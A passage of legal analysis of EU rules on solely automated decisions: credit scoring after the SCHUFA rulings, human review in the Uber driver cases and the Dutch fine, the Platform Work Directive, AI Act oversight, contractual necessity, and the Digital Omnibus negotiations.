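An explanation can also be false, as CK had reason to suspect. The Vienna court's expert wanted her to receive a list of scores for the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule. Such a list may contain other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. If an agency believes the material is protected, paragraph 76 requires it to hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much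 the person may see.

The agency therefore cannot decide that secrecy outweighs the person's right to know, and a national legislature cannot decide this in advance for every case. In paragraph 75, the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court's approach seems a sensible balance, since competitors do not get the formula and somebody outside the company can still check it. But the process is slow. CK's dispute was over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling.

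### How national courts have applied the ruling

The right to this explanation applies only if there has been a decision, so people who want an explanation have to show that a business used their score against them. Courts in Germany and Austria have been strict about this. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) took the view that a claimant who wanted to stop automated scoring altogether could not get an injunction without setting out a decision that rested decisively on the score.

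The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reached a similar result in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in an agency's database in 2019. Companies of this kind may automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments if the score is too low. A lower court thought it was enough that the score was generally a decisive factor for the agency's customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the lower court had made no finding about an actual decision or its effect on the man. It held that the possibility that someone had used the score against him was not enough.

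This rule is hard on applicants, who rarely know why a bank turned them down. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, made their position easier on 21 October 2026. According to Bergmann's *SCHUFA-Score* (2026), SCHUFA had sent the claimants in four cases a copy of their data in 2023, including their scores, the types of data used, and the values it had passed to businesses over the previous twelve months. The claimants wanted to know more about how the scores were calculated, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly agreed with them.

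The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the parts of those judgments that went against SCHUFA. Bergmann reports that it found the Dresden court had not properly examined whether there had been an automated decision with serious effects. The cases will be heard again in Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). But the Bundesgerichtshof also told lower courts how claimants can prove their case. Hesse explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) that consumers need only show that a business received their score and made an unfavourable decision around the same time. Courts then presume that the score was decisive.

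In the three lenders' cases, this matters more than the exact meaning of "draws strongly". An applicant refused by the 70 per cent lender does not have to work out how it treats other people. If SCHUFA wants to show that its score made little difference, it will need evidence of how the lender used the score, so it has a good reason to collect that evidence from its customers. Even an applicant to the lender with ten equal inputs can start with the presumption in their favour, although SCHUFA should be able to rebut it in that case.

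The ruling still gives people no right to a detailed explanation before something has gone wrong. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but calls this restriction a serious mistake because it turns a right that should let people control the use of their data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. She has a point, because an applicant who learns about a problem only after a refusal may already have lost the flat or the loan. However, the CJEU noted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a separate part of Article 15 lets people check that the data about them are correct. They can therefore look for somebody else's debt in their file before applying for anything, even if they cannot yet find out how much it affects their score.

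The courts have not settled how much SCHUFA must explain after a refusal. Hesse reports that the Bundesgerichtshof considers the information SCHUFA provided in 2023 insufficient if the claimants turn out to have a right to an explanation. The Dresden court must decide what else SCHUFA would have to tell them.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA has meanwhile changed its scoring. Blasek's slides describe six scores for different industries, drawn from more than 250 criteria. Bergmann reports that SCHUFA began using a new score with twelve published criteria in March 2026, replacing a basic score dating from 2008. The criteria include missed payments and the age of a person's oldest bank contract, and an existing property loan can add up to 55 points. SCHUFA plans to phase out the old method by the end of 2028, so lenders may use either for some time.

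A shorter list of criteria makes it much easier to give the kind of explanation the CJEU described. Someone who can see that a mortgage is worth up to 55 points can work out roughly how a change in their circumstances would affect their score. But in a parliamentary question published with the government's answer (Bundestag, 2026), the questioners argued that the new model leaves the structural problems in place and that people still depend on assessments they can barely understand.

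The new score does not change SCHUFA's position under Article 22. Whether a score is a decision depends on how strongly lenders draw on it, and they may well draw more strongly on one that is easier to understand. Applicants can now look up all twelve criteria, but these don't show what score a particular bank requires. Germany also has a new statutory rule on scoring, which Hubrig dates to 20 November 2026.

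## When human involvement is real in law: dismissals, deactivations and hiring

A controller can avoid the necessity question by adding a human reviewer, because Article 22 does not restrict decisions that a person actually considers. This is easy if the reviewer does little more than click a button, so regulators and courts have had to work out how to tell real review from nominal review. The best-documented disputes come from ride-hailing, where a platform closed drivers' accounts and then said that its staff had checked each case.

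### The regulators' test

The standard test comes from the WP251 guidelines, which the EU's national data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. At its core, the test requires that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch driver cases. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data.

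Authority depends partly on the job description. A customer service agent who can only pass a complaint to another department has none. An officer may have authority on paper but not use it, for example if managers question officers whenever they depart from the software but never when they agree with it. Competence means knowing enough about the subject and the system to recognise a wrong output.

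The requirement about data matters most in practice, because a reviewer who sees only the output has no basis for disagreeing with it. In the loan example from the first section, an officer whose screen shows only a score of 91 and a threshold of 93 can confirm only that the score is too low. An officer who can also see the payment history and phone the applicant about an unpaid bill might discover that the bill belongs to someone else. A passage of WP251 in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, similarly treats a decision as not solely automated if a person reviews the automated process and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

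The guidelines also tell controllers to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of their data processing.

WP251 doesn't bind the courts, and it gives no figures for how many minutes a reviewer needs for each file or how often to expect a real reviewer to disagree with the software. A court deciding whether a review was nominal must therefore rely on whatever evidence the controller can produce.

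### Uber's risk team

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told all four that the decision was final, but told only one of them what he had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

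Uber said that its staff had made these decisions. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. As described, this is a strong form of prior review, since either employee could prevent the closure.

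The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021 and found meaningful human intervention. Two years later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the same procedure for three of the four drivers. Uber had described how its team was supposed to work but offered little evidence of what the team had done in these cases. Uber said that risk staff in Kraków had investigated each fraud signal manually, but it did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had decided whether to close an account based on a conversation with the driver after a temporary block.

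BDK Advokati adds that Uber never explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

The remaining driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. The interview is reasonable evidence that somebody spent time on his case and could learn something the software lacked. It is weaker evidence that the interviewer had authority to keep the account open, because an employee can conduct an interview without having that power.

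A platform might object that this standard favours conversation over careful work. An employee who spends an hour comparing a driver's GPS records with his fares has reviewed the case more thoroughly than one who phones him for two minutes, and may have good reason not to warn a suspected fraudster. The objection is fair, but Uber could have used records instead of interviews to show that its staff reviewed the cases. If its team had cleared, say, 150 of the last 1,000 drivers the software flagged, a table showing this would probably have helped Uber more than its protocols did. Notes on the three drivers' files would also have helped, because a good general record does not prove that anyone looked at a particular case.

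The case arose from the drivers' requests for information, so the finding about human involvement also determined what Uber had to tell them. Metikoš explains that the court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions. The three drivers whose review was nominal were therefore entitled to an explanation, but the interviewed driver was not.

The court's reading gives controllers another reason to add a person, because a real reviewer removes both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain the algorithm. Metikoš considers this reading understandable but wrong, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. The Austrian data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information although the decision was not solely automated. A driver may learn from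 an interview what he is accused of, but he is unlikely to learn how the software arrived at the accusation.

The other two cases concerned systems that had no comparable team of reviewers. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes on the two platforms that the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, rating drivers, calculating prices and "fraud probability scores", and deactivating accounts. At first instance in 2021, the District Court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

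Uber and Ola also argued that they had to keep their methods secret so that fraudsters could not learn how to avoid detection. The court replied that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could give a partial explanation that still protected their secrets. Jacob Turner, a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer on comparative law, writes for Fountain Court Chambers (2023) that the court weighed secrecy against the harm that unexplained automated dismissals do to workers. The companies' reasoning has a gap that often appears in the necessity argument too, because a good reason for withholding some details does not justify withholding all of them.

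In October 2023, the court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling to give the drivers their information. It ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The 825 million euro fine

The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber was simpler, because the authority found no human reviewer. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The French regulator passed the matter to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

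The fine covers the automatic suspensions and permanent removals described in the first section. The French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them. The European Data Protection Board notes that the authority also found Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and that Uber has since ended both violations.

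Uber's defence differs between suspected fraud and low ratings. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the fraud flags covered drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours or to accept trips they did not mean to complete. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It did not say that a person had reviewed a case before the suspension began. This part of the defence therefore depends on whether a short suspension is serious enough to count as a consequential decision. A driver who loses a weekend's earnings has a much stronger case that it is than one who cannot work for an hour.

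The authority found that software alone had permanently removed some drivers for low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber said it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. But this is the journalist's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that Uber admitted it. The appeal may settle the question.

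Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That is about 6.5 million euros per driver. However, the count of 126 covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total for automated suspensions, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

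European regulators set fines according to company size. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about 44.5 billion euros, so the legal maximum of 4 per cent would be 1.78 billion. The Dutch regulator fined Uber a little under half of that.

Uber is not reported to have argued that automatic deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers. It may have made that argument to the authority, since neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web covered it in August. Uber says that people already reviewed every permanent deactivation, so it would struggle to argue that people could not do this work. It could still argue that it has to block a driver temporarily before a person reviews the case, as a bank does with a suspicious payment. That argument would be reasonable for a driver accused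 of assaulting a passenger but much weaker for one accused of taking a detour, because Uber can refund an inflated fare the next day.

Platforms can hardly add a person to some of their decisions. WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of drivers, argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its system sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who gets the ride. An employee could not approve each of these decisions while the passenger waits. If a court agrees that they are consequential, Uber will need an exception or a different way of setting pay, such as a published tariff per kilometre and per minute.

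### Platform workers: a person must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter about account closures than Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 10(5) of the Directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. It has no exception for automation that is necessary for a contract, so a platform cannot avoid the rule by proving necessity.

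The rule also covers temporary suspensions, with no exemption for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m., the platform needs somebody on duty who can block the driver. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or between five and six full-time staff at 1,650 hours each. A large platform can afford this. A small delivery company with 200 couriers would find it harder, though it could pay managers to be on call.

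The words "taken by a human being" alone do not prevent nominal review, since a person who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day has arguably taken 400 decisions. The directive's other provisions help by requiring platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for using that authority. This protection, which WP251 lacks, is sensible because a reviewer who fears for their job has a strong reason to agree with the software.

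The directive also closes the gap that Metikoš criticised, at least for platform workers. They have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so the platform cannot avoid explaining itself by adding a person to the process. When the platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under these rules, the interviewed Uber driver would have been entitled to an explanation too.

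Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The date of their own country's legislation matters more to an individual driver, because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a government is late, a driver there still has to rely on Article 22 and existing national law.

### Hiring and the AI Act

Hiring raises a problem that account closures do not, because an employer can have a person choose every hire while software rejects other applicants without human review. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications carefully and invites eight people to interview. The employer can truthfully say that a person decides whom to hire, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 1,950 applicants, whose applications no one opened. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment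 without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

The employer could ask the recruiter to confirm the 1,950 rejections. If the recruiter does this in a four-hour afternoon, each applicant gets about seven seconds, and it would be hard to argue that the recruiter considered all the relevant data. Spending three minutes on each applicant would take almost 98 hours, about two and a half weeks of full-time work. An employer that doesn't want to pay for this may have a reasonable argument that the first sift has to be automatic, but it then needs an exception like any other controller. If it bought the ranking from another company and follows it closely, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the supplier may need one too.

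The EU's AI Act approaches oversight through the design of the software. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, along with systems used for promotion and dismissal, for assessing people's creditworthiness and for deciding on public benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

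- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

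This list is more specific than WP251 about what a reviewer has to understand, and it names automation bias. However, Article 14 does not require a person to review every case. A recruiter who watches the system's rejection rates and could switch it off might satisfy much of it without reading any rejected applications. The blog of Meelo, a software vendor, usefully suggests that companies in this position ask whether their thresholds send files to the right level of review or "pronounce the refusal themselves". If the thresholds do issue refusals, an employer can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still need an exception under Article 22.

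Requiring awareness of automation bias is also odd, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. A supplier can show that it put a warning in the manual or on the screen, but it would take experiments to find out whether the warning changes what reviewers do.

The duties in Article 14 were due to apply to hiring, credit and benefit systems from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, job applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

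| | Article 22 GDPR, as read in WP251 | Platform Work Directive | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any consequential decision | Restricting, suspending or closing a platform worker's account, or similar harm | Uses classed as high-risk, including hiring, credit and benefits |
| Must a person decide each case? | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes | No, but someone must be able to oversee and override the system |
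| Can a controller avoid this by proving necessity? | Yes, for a contract | No | Not relevant, as no rule requires a person to decide |
| Date | Applies since May 2018 | National law due by 2 December 2026 | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |

Regulators will look at hiring before then. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. In these yearly actions, national authorities that choose to take part investigate the same subject in their own countries and pool their findings. An employer like the one in the example above should expect questions about the 1,950 applications, and it will not be able to answer them just by showing that it has a recruiter on its organisation chart.

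### What the tests examine

The guidelines, judgments and statutes use different words, but an authority or court applying them will mostly look for evidence of four things:

- **Authority.** The reviewer could change the outcome without asking the software's owner for permission, and would not suffer for doing so.
- **Time.** The reviewer had long enough to consider the case. No text sets a minimum, but the number of files a person closed in a day is easy to check.
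- **Information.** The reviewer saw more than the system's output, ideally including the affected person's own account.
- **A record of changed outcomes.** The controller can point to cases in which a reviewer departed from the output, and to what the reviewer did in the case under dispute.

Controllers can produce all of this evidence at modest cost, and it distinguishes Uber's interview from its unexplained deactivations. But none of it shows whether the reviewers made the decisions more accurate.

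Suppose that a platform's software proposes to close 1,000 drivers' accounts for fraud, and 100 of the drivers are innocent. One reviewer overrides 60 of the proposals, saving 50 innocent drivers and letting ten fraudsters stay, so wrong decisions fall from 100 to 60. A second reviewer, given the same files, also overrides 60 but saves only ten innocent drivers and lets 50 fraudsters stay, so wrong decisions rise to 140. Both reviewers had the same authority, time and information, and both can show a court 60 changed outcomes, so in law their involvement is equally real.

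The record of changed outcomes can also understate how carefully staff review cases. If the software were right about all 1,000 drivers, a careful reviewer would change nothing, just like one who approved every decision without checking. A platform worried about this might encourage its staff to override a few cases each month, which would improve its legal position but make its decisions worse.

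The law has good reasons to accept this limitation. A court can find out fairly quickly whether an employee opened a file, but finding out whether each of 1,000 drivers committed fraud could take years. A person may also be entitled to have somebody consider their case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But a platform that says its reviewers protect against mistakes needs evidence that none of these rules requires it to collect. It could take a random sample of the accounts its reviewers closed and those they kept open, have a second team investigate each one without seeing the first decision, and count how many the reviewers got right.

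## When automation is necessary for a contract

A controller without real reviewers needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22. Private companies have good reason to prefer the contract exception. Few statutes authorise a company to turn people away automatically, and customers can refuse or withdraw their consent, but almost every lender, employer and platform makes contracts.

### What the exception covers

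Article 22(2)(a) allows a solely automated decision that is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person. "Entering into" covers decisions made before there is a contract, such as whether to grant a loan or invite someone to an interview, and "performance" covers decisions under an existing contract, such as whether to close a driver's account.

Read literally, the exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract hardly seems to cover refusals, because a bank that refuses an applicant never enters into a contract with her. The data protection authorities avoid this result by accepting that a company may need automated decisions to choose whom to contract with. That seems the better reading, since otherwise this part of the exception would cover only approvals, which people rarely complain about.

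The contract exception is harder for credit agencies to use, because they have no contract with the loan applicant. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an agency needs its own exception when lenders draw strongly on its score. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the agency could argue that the bank's contract is enough. It would then have to show that its score was necessary for a contract that another company makes, on terms the agency doesn't set. The court did not address this argument in SCHUFA, because the case concerned the exception for decisions authorised by statute.

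Anyone who relies on the contract exception must prove that it applies. Even then, the exception only allows them to skip human review before the decision, and they must still provide it afterwards on request.

### Thirty thousand job applications

The data protection authorities' WP251 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly. A controller has to consider whether it could use a less privacy-intrusive method, and automation is not necessary if an effective one exists. But the guidelines also say that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical or impossible.

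The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job. The employer may find it "not practically possible" to identify suitable candidates without first using fully automated means to sift out irrelevant applications. In that case, the guidelines say, automated decisions may be necessary to draw up a shortlist.

If a recruiter had to consider every rejection before it went out, the decisions would not be solely automated and the employer would not need an exception. The authorities therefore accept that an employer can sometimes reject people whose applications nobody has read, which is a real concession to the necessity argument.

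How often a high volume of applications makes automation necessary depends on what it means for human review to be "practically possible". Suppose an employer receives 30,000 applications and a recruiter needs three minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 1,500 hours, which is most of a year for one recruiter or four weeks for ten. At 60,000 euros a year per recruiter, that costs about 55,000 euros, which is far too much to spend on filling one junior post. If the employer is hiring 200 trainees, the cost is about 270 euros per trainee, which many employers would consider an ordinary recruitment expense. The number of applications is the same in both cases, so volume alone can't determine whether automation is necessary.

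The example is also about *irrelevant* applications. If the job is driving a lorry, software can reject everyone without a lorry licence, and a recruiter who checked those rejections would find little to disagree with apart from the occasional misread form. If 8,000 qualified drivers remain, using software to rank them and reject all but 50 is much more debatable, and the example supports it less. The employer could still argue that it cannot read 8,000 applications, but it would have to make that argument separately, with its own figures.

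An employer could also have people review only some of the applications. A recruiter could spend 25 hours on the 500 applicants who came closest to the shortlist, since a small ranking error is most likely to have changed their results. If 2 per cent of the rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need about 150 more hours. Neither option would give every applicant a prior review, but an employer that had considered them would be much better placed to say it had looked for a less intrusive method, as the guidelines require.

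### How the Court of Justice reads "necessary"

Court rulings on contractual necessity carry more weight than the guidelines. The main rulings concern a related rule, Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, which lets a company process personal data when necessary for a contract with the person.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, arose after the German competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites without the users' consent. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, because it had promised them personalised content and a seamless experience across its services.

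The CJEU held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" for a purpose that is integral to what the company has agreed to provide. The company must show that it could not achieve the contract's main subject matter without the processing. If there are "workable, less intrusive alternatives", the processing is not necessary, even if it is useful or the contract mentions it. The Court accepted that personalised content can be useful to users but doubted that a social network needs it, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. It left the final assessment to the German court.

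*Mousse* (C-394/23), decided on 9 January 2025, applied the same test to a much smaller matter, a customer's title. The online ticket seller SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a train ticket. Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, complained to the French data protection authority, which found nothing wrong. The company said it needed the title to address customers in the customary way.

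The CJEU found that a title is not objectively indispensable for a rail journey, and that a polite greeting suitable for everyone would work just as well. The company could also point to night trains, where some carriages are reserved for one gender, but the Court said this could not justify collecting the title of every customer, including those who travel by day.

A ride-hailing platform has to show that automation is necessary for each kind of decision it automates. It may need to block a driver at once when a passenger reports an assault, but that doesn't justify automatically closing accounts over low ratings.

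The word "workable" is just as important, because it suggests that an alternative does not have to perform equally well and can be somewhat slower or more expensive. The limit is unclear, because neither judgment gives a figure.

It is debatable whether this test also applies to Article 22. One reason to think it does is that the regulation uses the same word in both places for much the same purpose. Article 22 also deals with the more serious intrusion, so it would be odd if a company had to meet a strict test to ask for a customer's title but a looser one to refuse her a loan without anyone reading her application.

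There are two decent arguments against a strict test. First, it harms companies more under Article 22 than under Article 6. A company that fails the test in Article 6 can often turn to another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, but under Article 22 its only alternatives are consent or a statute. Second, if a court applied the words about the main subject matter literally, the exception would cover almost nothing, which the legislature presumably didn't intend. Banks made loans for centuries before they had computers, so no bank could say that lending is impossible without automation.

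Asking whether human review is workable answers both objections fairly well. The exception can still apply, because reading every application is sometimes unworkable, as in the example of the popular employer. The burden also stays on the controller, who has to explain why a narrower form of review would not work either.

### Is speed part of an instant loan?

Suppose a lender advertises a loan of 10,000 euros with an answer in 60 seconds. The lender says that it sells speed, and that a customer who preferred to wait for an officer could have gone to a branch of another bank. On that view, a loan with a two-day wait is a different product.

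The applicant can reply that the contract is about borrowing money and paying it back. The lender makes its decision before the contract exists, so deciding quickly is not part of performing it. Advertising the loan as "instant" does little to help the lender, since under *Meta* a company cannot make processing necessary by writing it into its terms. The lender also gains from speed, because an applicant who gets an answer in 60 seconds has no time to compare offers.

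Neither side is entirely right, because speed matters more to some borrowers than to others. A borrower whose boiler has broken in January benefits from a quick answer, whether or not it also suits the lender, but someone consolidating old debts over seven years can probably wait a few days.

But the lender's argument is much stronger for approvals than for refusals. An instant approval gets the customer with the broken boiler her loan, while the only benefit to her of an instant refusal is that she can try elsewhere sooner. The lender could provide that benefit by telling her within 60 seconds that it cannot approve her application automatically and that an officer will look at it by the next day. She could then apply to another lender or wait for the officer's decision. So even if speed is part of the product, it doesn't follow that the lender must issue final refusals without a person.

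The position changes with the size of the loan. Suppose a shopper wants to pay for a pair of shoes costing 80 euros in instalments, and the lender earns 3 euros on each such purchase. If the software refuses 20 per cent of shoppers, the lender earns 2.40 euros per application on average. On the earlier assumptions about officers' time and pay, the comparison looks like this:

| | Cost per application | Share of €2.40 earned per application |
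|---|---|---|
| Officer reviews every refusal | €1.80 | 75% |
| Officer reviews refusals on request | €0.18 | 7.5% |

A lender that had to spend three-quarters of its revenue on reviewers would probably stop offering the product, so it has a reasonable case that prior review is unworkable. That case is about cost, and the lender should say so. Speed adds some support, because a shopper at a till or an online checkout has little use for an answer the next day. For the 10,000-euro loan, the same 1.80 euros is trivial beside several hundred euros of interest, so a claim that reviewing refusals is unworkable would be hard to take seriously.

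Small contracts can't safely be assumed to fall outside Article 22, since the CJEU dealt with CK's phone contract, worth 10 euros a month, under the same rules. The refusal over the 80-euro shoes may still be too minor for the article to apply.

A lender that is unsure whether automation is necessary for its contracts might ask for explicit consent instead. Consent has to be free, which is doubtful if applicants can only get the loan by agreeing to automation. The lender can solve this by letting applicants choose a slower review by a loan officer. But it will then find it very hard to argue that automation is necessary, since some customers get the same contract without it. A lender should therefore decide which exception it wants to rely on before designing the application form.

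### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission wants to settle much of this argument by changing the test. Its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would allow a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a marked-up copy of the proposal on which member states' governments began negotiations.

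The Commission also proposed new opening words for the article. It currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and then lists exceptions. Under the proposal, a decision may be solely automated "only where" one of three conditions applies. Logically, this is nearly the same rule, since anything outside the three conditions remains unlawful. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read conditions for a permission more broadly.

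In recital 38 of the proposal, the Commission cites legal certainty as its reason and specifies that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. It adds that when several equally effective automated solutions exist, the controller should choose the least intrusive.

On that reading, the necessity test would still restrict what data a lender uses, but it would have almost no bearing on whether a person should be involved. Suppose a lender has two models that predict defaults equally well, one using twelve items from a credit file and the other using the applicant's browsing history as well. The lender would have to choose the first. It would not have to compare either model with an officer who reviews refusals, because the comparison is only between automated solutions.

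There is still a good case for the change, because a lender cannot easily plan around a test that depends on how a court will interpret "workable" in five years. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the sentence about human alternatives the Commission's "most useful clarification" of Article 22. Writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, which supported much of the package, he objects to leaving such questions to regulators whose readings of the GDPR he considers too strict. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft also regards the change as a clarification.

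Supporters could also argue that a strict necessity test encourages nominal human review. A lender that fears failing the test can have an employee approve each refusal, perhaps 400 a day, and claim that Article 22 does not apply. Under a looser test, the lender could admit that the decision is automated, and the applicant would at least have a recognised right to human intervention, which the Commission's text leaves in place. The argument is serious, but it assumes that authorities can't detect nominal review, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did detect it in Uber's case.

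EDRi, a digital rights group, objects that under the change Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, writes that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Judged by the "only where" wording alone, these objections are somewhat overstated, since the same three exceptions would remain. They are fair for the contract exception, because a controller that no longer has to consider human alternatives can satisfy it for nearly any contract.

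Legal certainty is also a weaker reason than it sounds. The Commission's wording makes the test more predictable by removing the question that controllers found hard to answer. The Commission could have made it more predictable without loosening it, for example by stating how many decisions, or what cost per decision, would make prior review impractical.

### What the member states did with it

The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, first rejected the change and then brought part of it back.

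The first draft dates from 20 February 2026, ten days after the EU's data protection authorities delivered their joint opinion on the package. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it, finding that the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 appeared to be gone. Many people who stopped following the negotiations at this point would have concluded that the matter was closed.

The question reopened in April, when Cyprus held the Presidency and chaired the negotiations. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency said its second draft took further account of the joint opinion. At the request of several governments, the draft kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. But recital 38 now said that a controller relying on the contract exception need not show that automation is the only way to reach the decision. The Presidency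 described this as a clarification that would make the article easier to apply.

The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed the same plan. Barczentewicz analysed it and found that the article had returned to the "right not to be subject" wording and that the Commission's clause on human alternatives remained only in recital 38. The next draft, in June, changed neither the article nor the recital, according to the table of changes in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

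| Text | Opening rule | What if a person could also decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | The article does not say. Under WP251, an effective, less intrusive method defeats necessity |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed "only where" a condition applies | Irrelevant, according to the article itself |
| Council, February 2026 | As in force | As in force |
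| Council, April to June 2026 | A right, as in force | Irrelevant or nearly so, according to recital 38 only |

Moving a sentence from an article to a recital weakens its legal force. A recital helps courts interpret the law, but it does not bind them as an article does and cannot override one. It can still influence a ruling, as in SCHUFA, where the CJEU relied on a recital when it decided that a score could be a decision.

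The Council also made a less noticed change to the wording. The present exception applies if the *decision* is necessary for a contract. UK Finance and AFME relied on this when they argued that a lender cannot make a loan without deciding whether to. The May draft instead requires "such processing" to be necessary, meaning automated processing. The trade bodies' argument would fail under that wording, because showing that a lender must make a decision would not show that the decision must be automated.

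The article and the recital would therefore be rather awkward to apply together. Suppose a lender could have officers read all its refusals for 1.80 euros per application but prefers not to. The lender would cite recital 38 to argue that the possibility of a human decision is no obstacle to automation, while a refused applicant would argue from the article and the *Meta* test that automated processing was not necessary because a workable alternative existed.

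A court could reconcile the two by reading the recital narrowly, so that the exception could apply even where a human could make the decision. The court could still ask whether human review was workable for the particular lender, at its volume and for loans of that size. Lenders would object, with some justification, that this reading is too narrow, because the recital is meant to make the exception easier to use. Until the CJEU ruled on it, the change would probably create as much uncertainty as it removed.

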